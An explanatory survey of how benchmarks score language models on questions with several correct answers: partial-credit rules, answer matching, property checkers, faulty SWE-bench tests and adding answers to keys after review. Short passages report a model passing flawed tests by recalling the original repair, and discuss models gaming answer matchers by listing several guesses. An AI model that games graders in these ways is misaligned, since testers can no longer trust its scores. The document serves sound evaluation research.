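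In *A comparison of scoring algorithms for multiple answer MC-exams*, Fischer, Bauer and Kopp (2005) compared three scoring rules on a 30-question exam taken by 420 medical students in Munich. The rules were exact match, a half-credit rule, and per-option credit with a deduction for each wrong decision. The half-credit rule gives one mark for finding all the correct options and half a mark for finding at least half of them. It separated strong students from weak ones best and gave the most consistent results across questions.

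*Pick-N multiple choice-exams* (Bauer, Holzer and colleagues, 2011) extended the work to six exams with 1,255 students and 180 questions. Half credit and proportional credit both did better than exact match, and half credit was slightly more reliable. The two studies share a university and a subject, so they are not fully independent. The result is still plausible, because exact match gives the same score to a student who nearly has the answer and one who has no idea.

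A tester can't simply copy the Munich rules for language models, because neither partial-credit rule in the larger study deducts anything for false choices. Schmidt, Raupach and colleagues (2022) point out in *Relation between examinees’ true knowledge and examination scores* that this is safe on this kind of question because the exam states how many options to mark. Göttingen's software also stops students from marking more than that number. On a select-all question without a limit, a model could get full marks by choosing all six options.

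Deductions are unpopular with human examiners. *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations*, a survey of German dental schools, found that the schools had no common rule for questions with several correct options and that none used negative points. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* advises against deductions on single-answer questions because they discourage students from answering and may be unlawful in Germany. The legal concern doesn't apply to a language model, so a tester can use deductions if the prompt explains them.

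### SATA-Bench

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) built *SATA-BENCH*, a benchmark consisting of 1,604 select-all questions in six domains. They made most of the questions from documents that already had several labels, using each document's labels as the correct options and drawing distractors at random from the labels it didn't have.

| Domain | Questions | Options | Average correct | Original source of the key |
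|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 328 | 3–15 | 2.8 | An existing set of questions about short texts |
| Laws | 311 | 15 | 5.3 | Subject tags from the EU's Publications Office |
| Biomedicine | 260 | 15 | 5.7 | Subject headings that experts gave to articles |
| Toxicity | 255 | 8 | 2.6 | Scores from a program that rates offensive text |
| News | 248 | 6 | 2.4 | Topic tags on Reuters articles |
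| Events | 202 | 6 | 2.6 | Event labels on biotechnology news |

Xu and colleagues removed questions that were vague, hard to read or nearly identical to others. Five people rated the clarity of each remaining question. At least two experienced annotators then checked its answer key, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. The annotators could see the original key and anonymous answers from four leading models, including Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. Seeing these answers may have biased the key towards them, and the researchers also scored the same four models on the benchmark.

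Labels are also a weak basis for a select-all answer key because a label that wasn't applied may still be correct. An indexer who tags an article "wheat" has not ruled out every other tag. In the toxicity questions, a category counts as correct if the program's scores for the two halves of a text add up to more than 1.5, so a category at 1.49 becomes a distractor. The annotators may have caught some of these cases, but the researchers don't claim that they caught them all.

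The researchers tested 27 models and told them that every question had at least two correct answers. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an exact match on 41.8% of the questions. Its precision was 87.5% and its recall 81.2%. Precision was above 80% for all but three small models, so most of the options they chose were correct, but models rarely chose the complete set of correct answers.

Most models chose too few options. Llama 3.1 70B chose an average of 1.1 fewer options than the key contained. Its precision of 89.6% tied for the highest of any model, but it matched the whole key on only 17.9% of questions. Crowd workers without special expertise also matched the whole key on 17.9% of questions, with a precision of 61%. Xu and colleagues didn't test experts, so nobody knows how high a competent person would score against these keys.

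### Missing knowledge, habit or a strict rule

Xu and colleagues tested several changes to the questions on three of the models, which averaged 33% on the original questions. Stating the number of correct options added 20.95 points. Splitting each question into single-answer ones added 12.53 points. For example, a question with three correct options and six wrong ones became three questions, each with one correct option and the same six wrong ones, and the model had to get all three right. With either change, the model no longer has to decide how many options to select, so some of the original failures came from that decision and not from ignorance about the options.

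Lack of knowledge probably explains some of the remaining failures. Even with the number of correct options stated, the three models failed 46% of the questions, although faulty answer keys must account for part of that.

Xu and colleagues suggest that models stop too early because developers mostly train and test them on single-answer questions, but they didn't test this by training a model differently. The explanation fits the weaker models, but the strongest ones show a pattern that a habit of picking one answer wouldn't produce. GPT-4.1 chose the right number of options on just 45.5% of the questions, yet it chose only 0.04 too few on average because it went over about as much as it went under.

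Some of the uncertainty comes from the labels. Models chose 1.7 options too few on average in biomedicine, but only 0.1 too few in news. A model can't infer from a medical article how many subject headings the indexer assigned. Stating the number of correct options also supplies this information, so the 20.95 points partly measure the effect of information that medical knowledge can't provide.

The strict rule also has a large effect. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) tested 29 small and mid-sized open models on questions from licensing exams in traditional Chinese medicine, including 2,386 with several correct options out of five. The best model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 79.5% on single-answer questions and 55.0% on these. It chose 3.4 options on average, compared with 3.5 in the answer keys, and its precision and recall were both above 90%. Those figures imply about 0.6 mistakes per question,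 or roughly 88% of options judged correctly. If the mistakes were independent, the model would get all five options right 53% of the time (0.88⁵), so the strict rule could account for its 55% score without any special weakness at select-all questions.

The smaller models in *TCMQA* behaved as if they were taking a single-answer test. Qwen3.5-2B chose only 1.8 options on average and got 4.9% of these questions completely right. Huang and colleagues limited replies to 16 tokens, or word fragments, which left no room for reasoning, so the tendency may be weaker when models can reason before answering. It also appeared on a cybersecurity test, where models gave a single letter on 10% to 33% of the multi-answer questions, according to *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026).

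An all-or-nothing rule cuts scores even on ordinary single-answer questions. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 88.2% when each question counted separately and 63.2% when it had to get every question in a group right to get credit.

The newest models in SATA-Bench date from April 2025, so 41.8% is a poor guide to what leading models could do in late 2026. Munot's experiments from October 2026 include a current OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, and suggest that models still have trouble deciding when to stop selecting options. The three decision models ranked every correct option above every distractor in 52% to 85% of the lists, depending on the model and dataset. Even with the probability cut-off that best separated correct options from wrong ones, which Munot chose after seeing the results, they recovered the exact set in only 34% to 64%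 of cases.

These models' probabilities have to add up to one, so the total is split among the correct options, often unevenly. When Munot offered five identical copies of a correct option, the gap between the highest and lowest probability averaged between 17 and 79 percentage points. A difference in knowledge can't explain that gap, because the copies had the same content. Decision models work differently from chatbots, however, and a chatbot that reasons about each option in writing may not have this problem.

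### Choice Funnel

Xu and colleagues designed a procedure called Choice Funnel to determine when a small model should stop selecting options. It uses the probability the model gives to each option letter, corrected for any general bias toward particular letters. The procedure selects the most probable option, removes it from the list and prompts the model again. After the first selection, it adds "None of the above" to the list. It stops when "None of the above" is the most probable option, or when one option gets more than 90% of the probability, which suggests that no other correct options remain to share it.

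On five small models without special training in reasoning, Choice Funnel raised the average exact match to 23.5%, from 18.9% when the models answered yes or no to each option separately. It also needed 64% fewer model runs. The best result was 29.3%, from Microsoft's Phi-3 7B, well below o3. Nearly all of Phi-3's gain came from the "None of the above" option, as it still scored 29.2% without the 90% limit. A better procedure can therefore get more complete answers from the same model, but these results don't establish how much of the remaining gap is due to missing knowledge.

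### Models that accept several options

A model can choose the right option on a single-answer question even if it would also mark some of the others as correct. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, tested for this in models from 2022 to 2024. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly whatever the order of the options, then turned each option into a true-or-false question.

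On questions from MMLU, GPT-4o accepted 95% of the correct options but rejected only 73% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the correct ones and rejected 42% of the wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the above", GPT-4o chose that replacement 60% of the time and Llama 3 70B 23% of the time. They concluded that models often pick the least incorrect option without ruling out the others.

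Another explanation is that these models tend to answer yes when shown a statement on its own. Some of the "wrong" options may also be true, given the faults that auditors have found in MMLU. Wang and colleagues also asked models to list every plausible option for questions they had previously got wrong. GPT-4o included the correct option 90% of the time and its earlier wrong answer 91% of the time. But asking for "plausible" options encourages a long list, so this is weak evidence about which options the model would mark as correct.

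Wang and colleagues found that models accepted too many options, while Xu and colleagues found that most models chose too few. The question format probably explains much of the difference. Xu and colleagues tested seven small models in two formats, reading probabilities from a full list in one and asking for a yes or no on each option in the other. The yes-or-no format lowered precision for all seven and raised recall for six. With it, DeepSeek's 8B model found 90% of the correct options, up from 46%, but its precision fell from 72% to 40%, and it got almost no complete sets right.

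Neither format is reliably better for exact match. Six of those seven small models scored higher with the yes-or-no format, but Munot's decision models scored higher with the list format in eight of nine comparisons. A tester who wants to know whether a model really rejects an option should try both.

### Instructions that imply one answer

The wording of an instruction can also indicate how many answers to give. In *Instruction Boundary*, Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested five models under seven kinds of prompt, using a mix of questions with one, several or no suitable options. On questions with several suitable options, no model got more than about 5% right under any prompt, and GPT-4o got none right under six of the seven. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o correctly answered 89% of the questions with one suitable option.

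Such low scores reflect the set-up more than the models' ability. Ling and colleagues took their multi-answer questions from MultiRC, which also supplied SATA-Bench's reading questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash never scored above about 5% on them, yet they matched 38% and 35% of the keys on SATA-Bench as a whole, where they were told that each question had at least two correct answers. In their sample prompts, Ling and colleagues asked "Which is the answer?", in the singular.

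Xu and colleagues made a similar mistake in two of their experiments. The average exact match fell from 33% to 30.5% when they told models to examine each option in turn, and to 28.4% when they gave worked examples. Both prompts began by asking for "the best answer" from four candidates, although the questions had several correct answers and often more than four options. The results therefore don't show that examining options one by one is useless.

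Careful wording doesn't remove the problem completely. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* describes a test in which the correct option was deleted and the instructions allowed "none" as a reply. The eleven models still chose an option on 12% to 97.5% of these questions, depending on the model.

### Finding every answer and choosing one

The main objection to select-all questions is that finding every correct option is a different ability from choosing one good course of action. In the server question, exact match gives zero to both the sound plan {A} and the reply {A, B}, although acting on {A, B} would destroy records the company may need.

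A model that gets full marks by selecting {A, C} has identified both sound steps, but its answer still doesn't show which step it would take first or whether it can weigh lost sales against the risk to the data.

A model can be much better at picking a correct option than at finding all of them. On SATA-Bench, o3's average precision was 87.5%, which means that an option picked at random from one of its replies would be correct about 87.5% of the time. Its exact-match score was 41.8%. That score is the relevant one for someone clearing a virus from a network, but it greatly understates how useful the model would be to someone who needs only one step that works.

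## Accepting any one of several answers in open questions

A tester can make a multiple-choice question more realistic by deleting the options and asking, "What would you do first?", since an engineer with a failing server doesn't get a list of six steps to choose from. The model then writes its own answer, and the grader has to decide whether it is one of the acceptable answers.

The tester can prepare a list of acceptable answers and have a script or a second language model check whether the reply matches one of them. For some questions, the tester can instead write a program that checks whether the reply does what the question asked.

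### What the options give away

Deleting the options also removes clues to the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B to pick the answer marked correct from the options alone, then tested it on questions they had not used in training.

| Benchmark | Chance score | Score from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
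| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Some of the clues are easy to spot. In one MMLU-Pro question about entropy, nine options gave a number with the unit J/K, and the option marked correct was "0" with no unit. Other clues are hard to remove. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, made partly to reduce this problem, yet the trained model scored higher on it (93%) than on the original (87%).

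These scores show how much a model can learn from the options, which may be more than models use in an ordinary test. Before the training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. But a tester who sees only the final score can't tell how much of it came from clues in the options.

### A list of reference answers

In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) built an early answer key that allowed several answers per question. They took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, which earlier researchers had treated as having one answer each. One question was when the first Harry Potter film came out, which could mean its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its release in cinemas on 16 November. More than half of the questions reserved for testing models had several answers.

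The key has two levels. Each distinct answer *Yⱼ* is a set of accepted wordings, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan", and no wording belongs to two answers. If one answer is enough, a script gives credit to a reply *r* when

*r* ∈ *Y*₁ ∪ *Y*₂ ∪ … ∪ *Yₙ*.

Min and colleagues asked models to find every answer and scored the replies with F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) for precision *P* and recall *R*. A model that gives only the cinema date has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 2/3. The rule above would give it full marks with the same answer key.

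Most of these questions have several answers because they leave something out. In a sample of 100, the most common cause was an unclear event (39%). For example, "get married" in a question about a television series could mean the informal wedding or the legal one. As with the question about buying alcohol, the key shouldn't simply accept either answer, so Min and colleagues paired each answer with a rewritten question for which only that answer was correct. A key for the server question could similarly say that copying the data is acceptable if the company can afford to pause sales.

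Finding all the answers is difficult. For the test questions, two workers searched Wikipedia separately, and a third checked and combined their lists when they differed. The first two workers' lists agreed with an F1 of only 60.8 out of 100. A sample of 50 checked lists scored 89 for agreement with the researchers' own judgement. Each training question had only one worker. These workers found several answers to 47% of the questions, compared with 51% and 56% in the two parts with more workers per question. Min and colleagues think these workers missed some answers.

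Lists of answers can also become very long. *ASQA* (2022), which reuses the ambiguous questions, found between 2 and 46 answers per question and dropped the 417 questions with more than six.

Even a complete list of answers can't include every wording.

### Comparing answers with a language model

Answer matching deals with the wording problem. In the version that Chandak and colleagues tested, the tester removes the options from a multiple-choice question and keeps the correct one as the reference answer. The model under test answers the question without seeing the options. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returns 1 for a match or 0 otherwise.

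They instruct the matcher to accept a reply only if it contains at least as much information as the reference. The reply can be more specific, so "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", and a number can be off by up to 1%. A judge model without a reference answer needs to know the subject because it has to decide whether the reply is correct, which the matcher doesn't have to do.

Chandak and colleagues first compared grading methods on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a rule-based program can check. Qwen2.5-7B answered the hardest problems, and the researchers measured how closely each method's marks agreed with the program's. They used Scott's pi,

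π = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*),

where *Pₒ* is the share of replies on which two graders agree and *Pₑ* is the share expected by chance, given how often they mark replies correct. Suppose 70% of the replies are correct and a careless grader passes everything. The grader agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but the average pass rate is 85%, so *Pₑ* is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 and π is about −0.18. Perfect agreement gives 1.

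| Grading method | π on MATH |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with a separate yes or no on each option | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Choosing the option the model finds the most likely continuation | 0.07 |

In 85% of the cases where ordinary multiple choice disagreed with the program, the model chose the right option but answered wrongly when given no options. The yes-or-no format produced nearly the right average, about 50% compared with 52% for answer matching, but the two methods often gave credit for different questions.

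The scripts marked the multiple-choice test correctly, so the 0.26 doesn't come from misread letters. But that test poorly measures whether the model can produce the answer itself. Some of the disagreement probably also arises because the model attempts each problem separately in each format.

Most text answers can't be checked by rule, so Chandak and colleagues also graded replies by hand. They had DeepSeek-V3 pick out the MMLU-Pro questions that still made sense without answer options, which cut 12,000 questions to 5,500. They drew 800 of these, balanced by subject, and gave 200 to each of four models. They also collected the four models' replies to all 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Two of the researchers graded independently, using web searches and calculators.

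Small Qwen3 matchers agreed with the human graders almost as closely as the humans agreed with each other, and larger matchers did as well as the humans. Judge models without a reference answer did much worse, and in more than 80% of their errors, the leading ones accepted a wrong reply. The human graders weren't experts in every subject and also relied on the reference answers. The comparison therefore shows that matchers apply reference answers about as well as people do, but it doesn't test whether those answers are correct.

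With the change of format, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku also rose in the rankings, while Microsoft's WizardLM 2 and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek's outputs fell. On GPQA-Diamond, scores dropped by more than 20 points, and the best model reached about 60%. Using a different matcher did not significantly change the rankings. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote shorter replies when they had no options to discuss.

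### When the reference is one answer among several

All the results from human grading come from questions with one correct answer. While grading, the two researchers also rated whether each question was specific enough without its options and whether it had a single answer. They kept only the questions that both approved, which left 493 of the 800 from MMLU-Pro and 126 of the 198 from GPQA-Diamond. This and the earlier filtering removed well over half of MMLU-Pro's questions, including many of those in law, psychology and history. Chandak and colleagues state that their results don't apply to questions with several correct answers.

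A matcher checks whether two answers are the same. If a question has only one correct answer, this also determines whether a reply is correct. Suppose 100 models give a first step for the failing server, and 55 say to switch to the standby while 40 say to copy the data. A faultless matcher with "switch to the standby" as its reference will reject all 40 replies that say to copy the data. A person with the same reference and instructions will reject them too, so π will be 1 even though both graders have marked 40 sound answers wrong.

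The obvious remedy is to give the matcher every acceptable answer, and Chandak and colleagues recommend listing as many different ones as possible. The tester then needs only one clear wording of each. But an agreement of 0.97 with one reference may not hold with ten, so the tester should have people grade a sample of the replies before relying on the matcher.

The key must also specify how exact a reply has to be. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) added an acceptable range to the numeric answers in a test of factual knowledge. One question asked for the length of a cycle race in 1989, and the answer in the key was 105 km. The grader used to reject "103 km" but now accepts anything from 103 to 107 km. These ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%. A range can also be too generous. When asked for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh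 Castle in 2018, a model can now give any figure between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157 and be marked correct.

Sometimes each acceptable answer has several parts. *EduExplain* (2026) tests whether a model can find a set of teaching resources that together explain something to a learner, and people have approved one or more sets for each question. If *R* is the set in the reply and *Gᵢ* is the *i*th approved set, the score is

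max over *i* of 2|*R* ∩ *Gᵢ*| / (|*R*| + |*Gᵢ*|),

which is the F1 against whichever approved set fits best. Suppose the key for the server contains two plans, "switch to the standby, then replace the disk" and "stop new orders, then copy the data". A reply with either plan earns 1. A reply that switches to the standby and then stops new orders earns 1/2, because it has one step from each plan and completes neither. A single list of four good steps would have treated both of its steps as correct.

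Other recent benchmarks require the complete set. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 research questions for models that can search the web, many of which have lists as answers. One asks for every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Naming the source and year keeps the list from changing. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the answer key, and any disagreement led to a further check of the key, the reviewer's answer and the question. A grader could use the same key for the request "Name one such country" and accept any country on the list.

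### Checking a property of the answer

Some questions have too many correct answers to list. *MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) includes the problem of finding a square table of numbers, or matrix, with zeros on the main diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else and a rank of at most 3. The rank is the smallest number of rows from which all the other rows can be built by adding and scaling. One solution puts (*i* − *j*)² in row *i* and column *j*. Multiplying every entry by the same positive number also gives a solution, so there are infinitely many.

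The tester can write a short program for this problem. It checks that the matrix has the requested size, that its diagonal contains only zeros, that all other entries are positive and that the rank is no more than 3. If every check passes, the reply earns the mark. In symbols, the program is a function *V* that returns 1 or 0 for any object *o*, and

A(Q) = {*o* : *V*(*o*) = 1}.

The program defines the acceptable answers without listing them. Of the 121 competition problems in MathConstruct, 56 originally asked for any one object with a given property, and the researchers adapted the others to fit this form.

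When an open question has several correct answers, a reference answer can make grading harder. If the task is to draw a network containing a loop, a triangle and a square are both correct, but a grader that only accepts matches to a reference triangle would reject the square. Checking a large network for a loop is also easier than deciding whether it has the same structure as a large reference network.

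Checkers can contain mistakes too. For MathConstruct, a program was also written to solve each problem, and the code was tested extensively and reviewed by a colleague. Five checkers still had to be corrected and five problems dropped in September 2025.

*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate review for 50 problems that require a construction. A language model drafts the instructions and people check them. The researchers then generate the checker's code and, with a model's help, compare it with the original problem. Finally, the checker has to accept a known solution. A checker that accepts only that solution would pass this test, so the human reviewers have to check separately whether it is too strict.

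A correct object also doesn't prove that the model solved the whole problem. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The answer is 2112. A program can confirm that an arrangement of 2112 tiles works, but this doesn't rule out an arrangement with fewer. Zhang and colleagues therefore grade the proof separately, and they lower a high proof mark when the model's construction fails.

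### Tests that reject correct programs

Software seems well suited to property checking because a tester can run the program and see whether it works. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses bugs that developers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix, which must pass hidden tests. Some of these tests failed before the developers' fix and passed afterwards, and the others check that nothing else has broken. In principle, any fix that works is accepted.

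The developers who wrote SWE-bench's tests had already chosen one fix for each problem. OpenAI reported in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that many of the tests were so specific that they could reject correct solutions. It had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench Verified still had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original repair that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

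In one task, the model must make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original developers chose and that the task description doesn't mention. If a model writes code that reads the hints correctly but gives the function another name, the tests stop with an error before checking what the code does.

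The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. About 49 of these (10% of the benchmark) had tests that were too closely tied to the original repair. Some of the other 362 problems may also have faults, but o3 passed their tests consistently, so any faults are less likely to make a task impossible.

This benchmark ranks OpenAI models, so the company has an interest in the result, but anyone can confirm the `get_annotation` case in the public code.

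A model can pass such tests by remembering the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced a setting with that name.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, human reviewers judged 249 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks (34%) to be broken, while a review led by AI agents counted 200 (27%). Some tests were too lenient rather than too strict and passed incomplete repairs. The human reviewers chose this as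 the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks.

A tester can reduce both faults by testing only behaviour the task describes, and by trying the tests on some incorrect programs and on several correct ones written by people who haven't seen the original repair.

The property the tester chooses to check can also reduce the question back to a single answer. Suppose the tester's program simulates the failing server and checks whether customers can place orders within five minutes. Switching to the standby passes, but copying the data fails because it pauses sales. If the program instead checks that no existing order has disappeared, both steps can pass. The tester must decide which result the question is about before writing any code.

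### Replies that list several answers

When an open question has no listed options, an uncertain model can give several answers to raise the chance that one matches. Suppose its three most likely answers have a 40%, 25% and 15% chance of being correct. It will be marked correct 40% of the time if it gives only the first, but 80% of the time if it lists all three and the grader accepts any match. The higher score doesn't reflect any additional knowledge.

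The matcher instructions from Chandak and colleagues could let a model gain credit by listing several answers, because they allow a reply to contain extra correct answers and tell the matcher not to assess correctness. The researchers didn't test whether models could exploit this. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) found that vague replies and replies with several answers generally didn't raise scores and often lowered them. They also found that right-or-wrong marking was harder to game than partial credit, and that one small matcher was unreliable.

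The simplest safeguard is to require one final answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) instructs the judge model to extract a single exact answer from the reply, or to write "None" if there isn't one. Haas and colleagues let a model discuss several candidate answers as long as it eventually commits to one. If it doesn't, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

Under their scoring, a list that doesn't commit to one answer gets no credit, but a wrong answer is worse. If a model attempts *a* of *N* questions and gets *c* right, its score is the F1 of *c*/*N* and *c*/*a*, which simplifies to 2*c*/(*N* + *a*). A wrong answer lowers the score by increasing *a*, while an uncommitted list leaves *a* unchanged.

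A tester who allows several answers can penalise the wrong ones. For the server question, where the acceptable answers are switching to the standby and copying the data, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | "Switch to the standby" | "Switch to the standby or copy the data" | "Switch to the standby or delete the logs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any match earns credit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One final answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
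| Share of the listed answers that are acceptable | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Every listed answer must be acceptable | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last rule is best when a wrong suggestion could do serious harm, since someone might act on any of the answers. If the instructions ask for one step, the one-final-answer rule is also fair, and it tests whether the model can decide on one answer.

Some established measures do not penalize wrong answers. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) explains that subspan exact match, as used on its list questions, gives credit whenever the reply includes every answer in the key, no matter how many wrong ones it also includes.

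In Gupta and colleagues' evaluation, "Canberra or Sydney" fails as an answer to a single-answer question about the capital of Australia. On list questions, they put replies that contain every correct answer and at least one wrong one in a separate category, "correct with extraneous answers". Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, the best system they tested, gave exactly the correct answers on 66.1% of the questions, and its replies fell into this category on 10.3%. The category doesn't separate guesses from honest mistakes, such as believing that Pluto is still a planet.

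Penalties for wrong additions make gaps in the key more harmful. If a reply offers switching to the standby or calling in the database specialist, and the key doesn't include the specialist, the strictest rule gives a fully acceptable reply a zero. Reviewers can add the missing answer after the test, but until then the model loses marks for a correct answer. The one-final-answer rule limits this risk, because the grader has only one answer to judge.

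Repeated attempts can have the same effect as a list of answers. On ComBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 65.4% per attempt but scored 75.3% when Zhang and colleagues counted only the best of four attempts at each problem. Someone with a reliable checker could get that benefit by running all four attempts and keeping one that passes. The engineer with the failing server has no checker and can't try four first steps in turn, so the relevant score is the single-attempt one.

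## Adding answers to the key after the test has been run

When a model gives an answer that the key doesn't list, the tester can review it after the test, add it to the key if it is sound, and mark all the replies again. This practice is called dynamic answer acceptance. It needs a fixed procedure, because a tester who adds good answers only when they happen to notice them will favour the models whose replies they read most closely.

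### The procedure

1. Collect every reply that didn't match the key, from every model.
2. Group the replies that give the same answer, so that reviewers judge each answer once.
3. Hide which model gave each answer, and mix in some answers already known to be right or wrong.
4. Have two experts judge each answer separately under a written standard, and a third settle any disagreement.
5. Add the accepted answers to the key, with a reason for each.
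6. Rescore the stored replies of every model.
7. Publish the new key with a version number and a list of changes.

Reviewers use the written standard to decide whether an answer is acceptable. For the server question, the standard could require a step that the engineer can take with the facts given, that doesn't put the data at greater risk, and that is specific enough to act on. "Call in the database specialist" would pass, but "Sort out the disk problem" would fail because it doesn't name a step.

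Adding an answer to the key can only raise scores when any one acceptable answer is enough, but it can also lower them when the question requires every answer. Suppose the key lists five computers with a virus, one model names those five and a sixth, and reviewers confirm that the sixth is infected and add it to the key. Under exact match, that model now gets full marks, while every model that named only the original five drops to zero.

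### Two models before and after a review

In a hypothetical example, two models take a test of 200 questions, each needing only one acceptable answer. Between them, they give 20 replies that don't match the key, all different. Reviewers accept 12 of these, 9 of them from model A.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that matched the original key | 188 | 192 |
| Score with version 1 of the key | 94.0% | 96.0% |
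| Unlisted replies reviewed | 12 | 8 |
| Unlisted replies accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Score with version 2 of the key | 98.5% | 97.5% |

Model B led by two points and now trails by one, although neither model's replies have changed. If the reviewers had accepted six replies from each model, both scores would have risen by three points and B would have kept its lead. Gaps in a key change the ranking only when they affect some models more than others. Here they affected A more, because it more often gave good answers that the key's writer hadn't thought of.

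### Pooled judging and its successors

The idea of judging what the systems return comes from search engine research. TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST, had assessors judge a pool of documents that competing systems found. Other researchers could reuse those judgements because each document had an identifier, so a program could look up whether an assessor had approved it.

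When TREC added question answering, the assessors judged short answers instead. *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000) reported that assessors legitimately disagreed about whether a reply answered the question, but that comparisons between systems stayed stable. Reusing the judgements was harder because an answer has no identifier. According to TREC's *Question Answering Collections*, two systems very seldom return exactly the same text, and a program can't easily tell whether a difference matters. NIST partly solved this by publishing answer patterns, which accept any text of a given form, such as a surname with or without a first name.

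Two decades later, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, used such patterns to score seven newer systems on 444 TREC questions. The patterns scored these systems 9.9 points lower on average than human judges did. The best system from 2002 beat all seven when the patterns were used, but OpenAI's InstructGPT came out 2.9 points ahead of it when people judged the answers. The patterns came from answers to the original evaluation, so they probably suited the older system's wording better.

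The 2020 EfficientQA competition used questions that people had typed into Google, with up to five reference answers for each. Three raters judged each system's replies definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*). Of the replies that matched no reference answer, 13% were judged definitely correct by at least two raters.

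Kamalloo and colleagues went further and added the accepted answers to the key. Twelve systems answered 301 Google questions, and grouping identical answers reduced 3,612 replies to 1,490. Two of the researchers, who could use a search engine, judged these without knowing which system had given an answer or whether it was already in the key. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), and a third person settled those. With the new key, the systems' scores rose by 24 points on average.

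In both projects, the review changed which system came first:

| System | Test | Matched the original key | Correct after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's UnitedQA | EfficientQA | 54.0% | 65.8% |
| Facebook's Hybrid | EfficientQA | 53.9% | 67.4% |
| UCL and Facebook's small system | EfficientQA | 33.4% | 39.4% |
| NAVER's RDR, also small | EfficientQA | 32.1% | 42.2% |
| EMDR², which searches Wikipedia | 301 questions | 53.2% | 73.1% |
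| InstructGPT without example answers | 301 questions | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT with 64 example answers | 301 questions | 33.9% | 75.8% |

InstructGPT's large gains come mainly from how it phrased its answers. Without examples to copy, it wrote whole sentences, which almost never match a short reference answer exactly. Half of the 493 correct answers rejected under exact match meant the same as an answer in the key, and answer matching would recover most of those without any review.

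Reviewers add most on questions with many possible answers. About a fifth of the 493 wrongly rejected answers were to such questions, including "what is an example of a government monopoly in the United States?" The Postal Service is a correct answer, but the key didn't include it. When Kamalloo and colleagues had GPT-4 compare replies with the original key, it accepted all but 137 of the 493, but it still rejected about half of those to questions with many possible answers.

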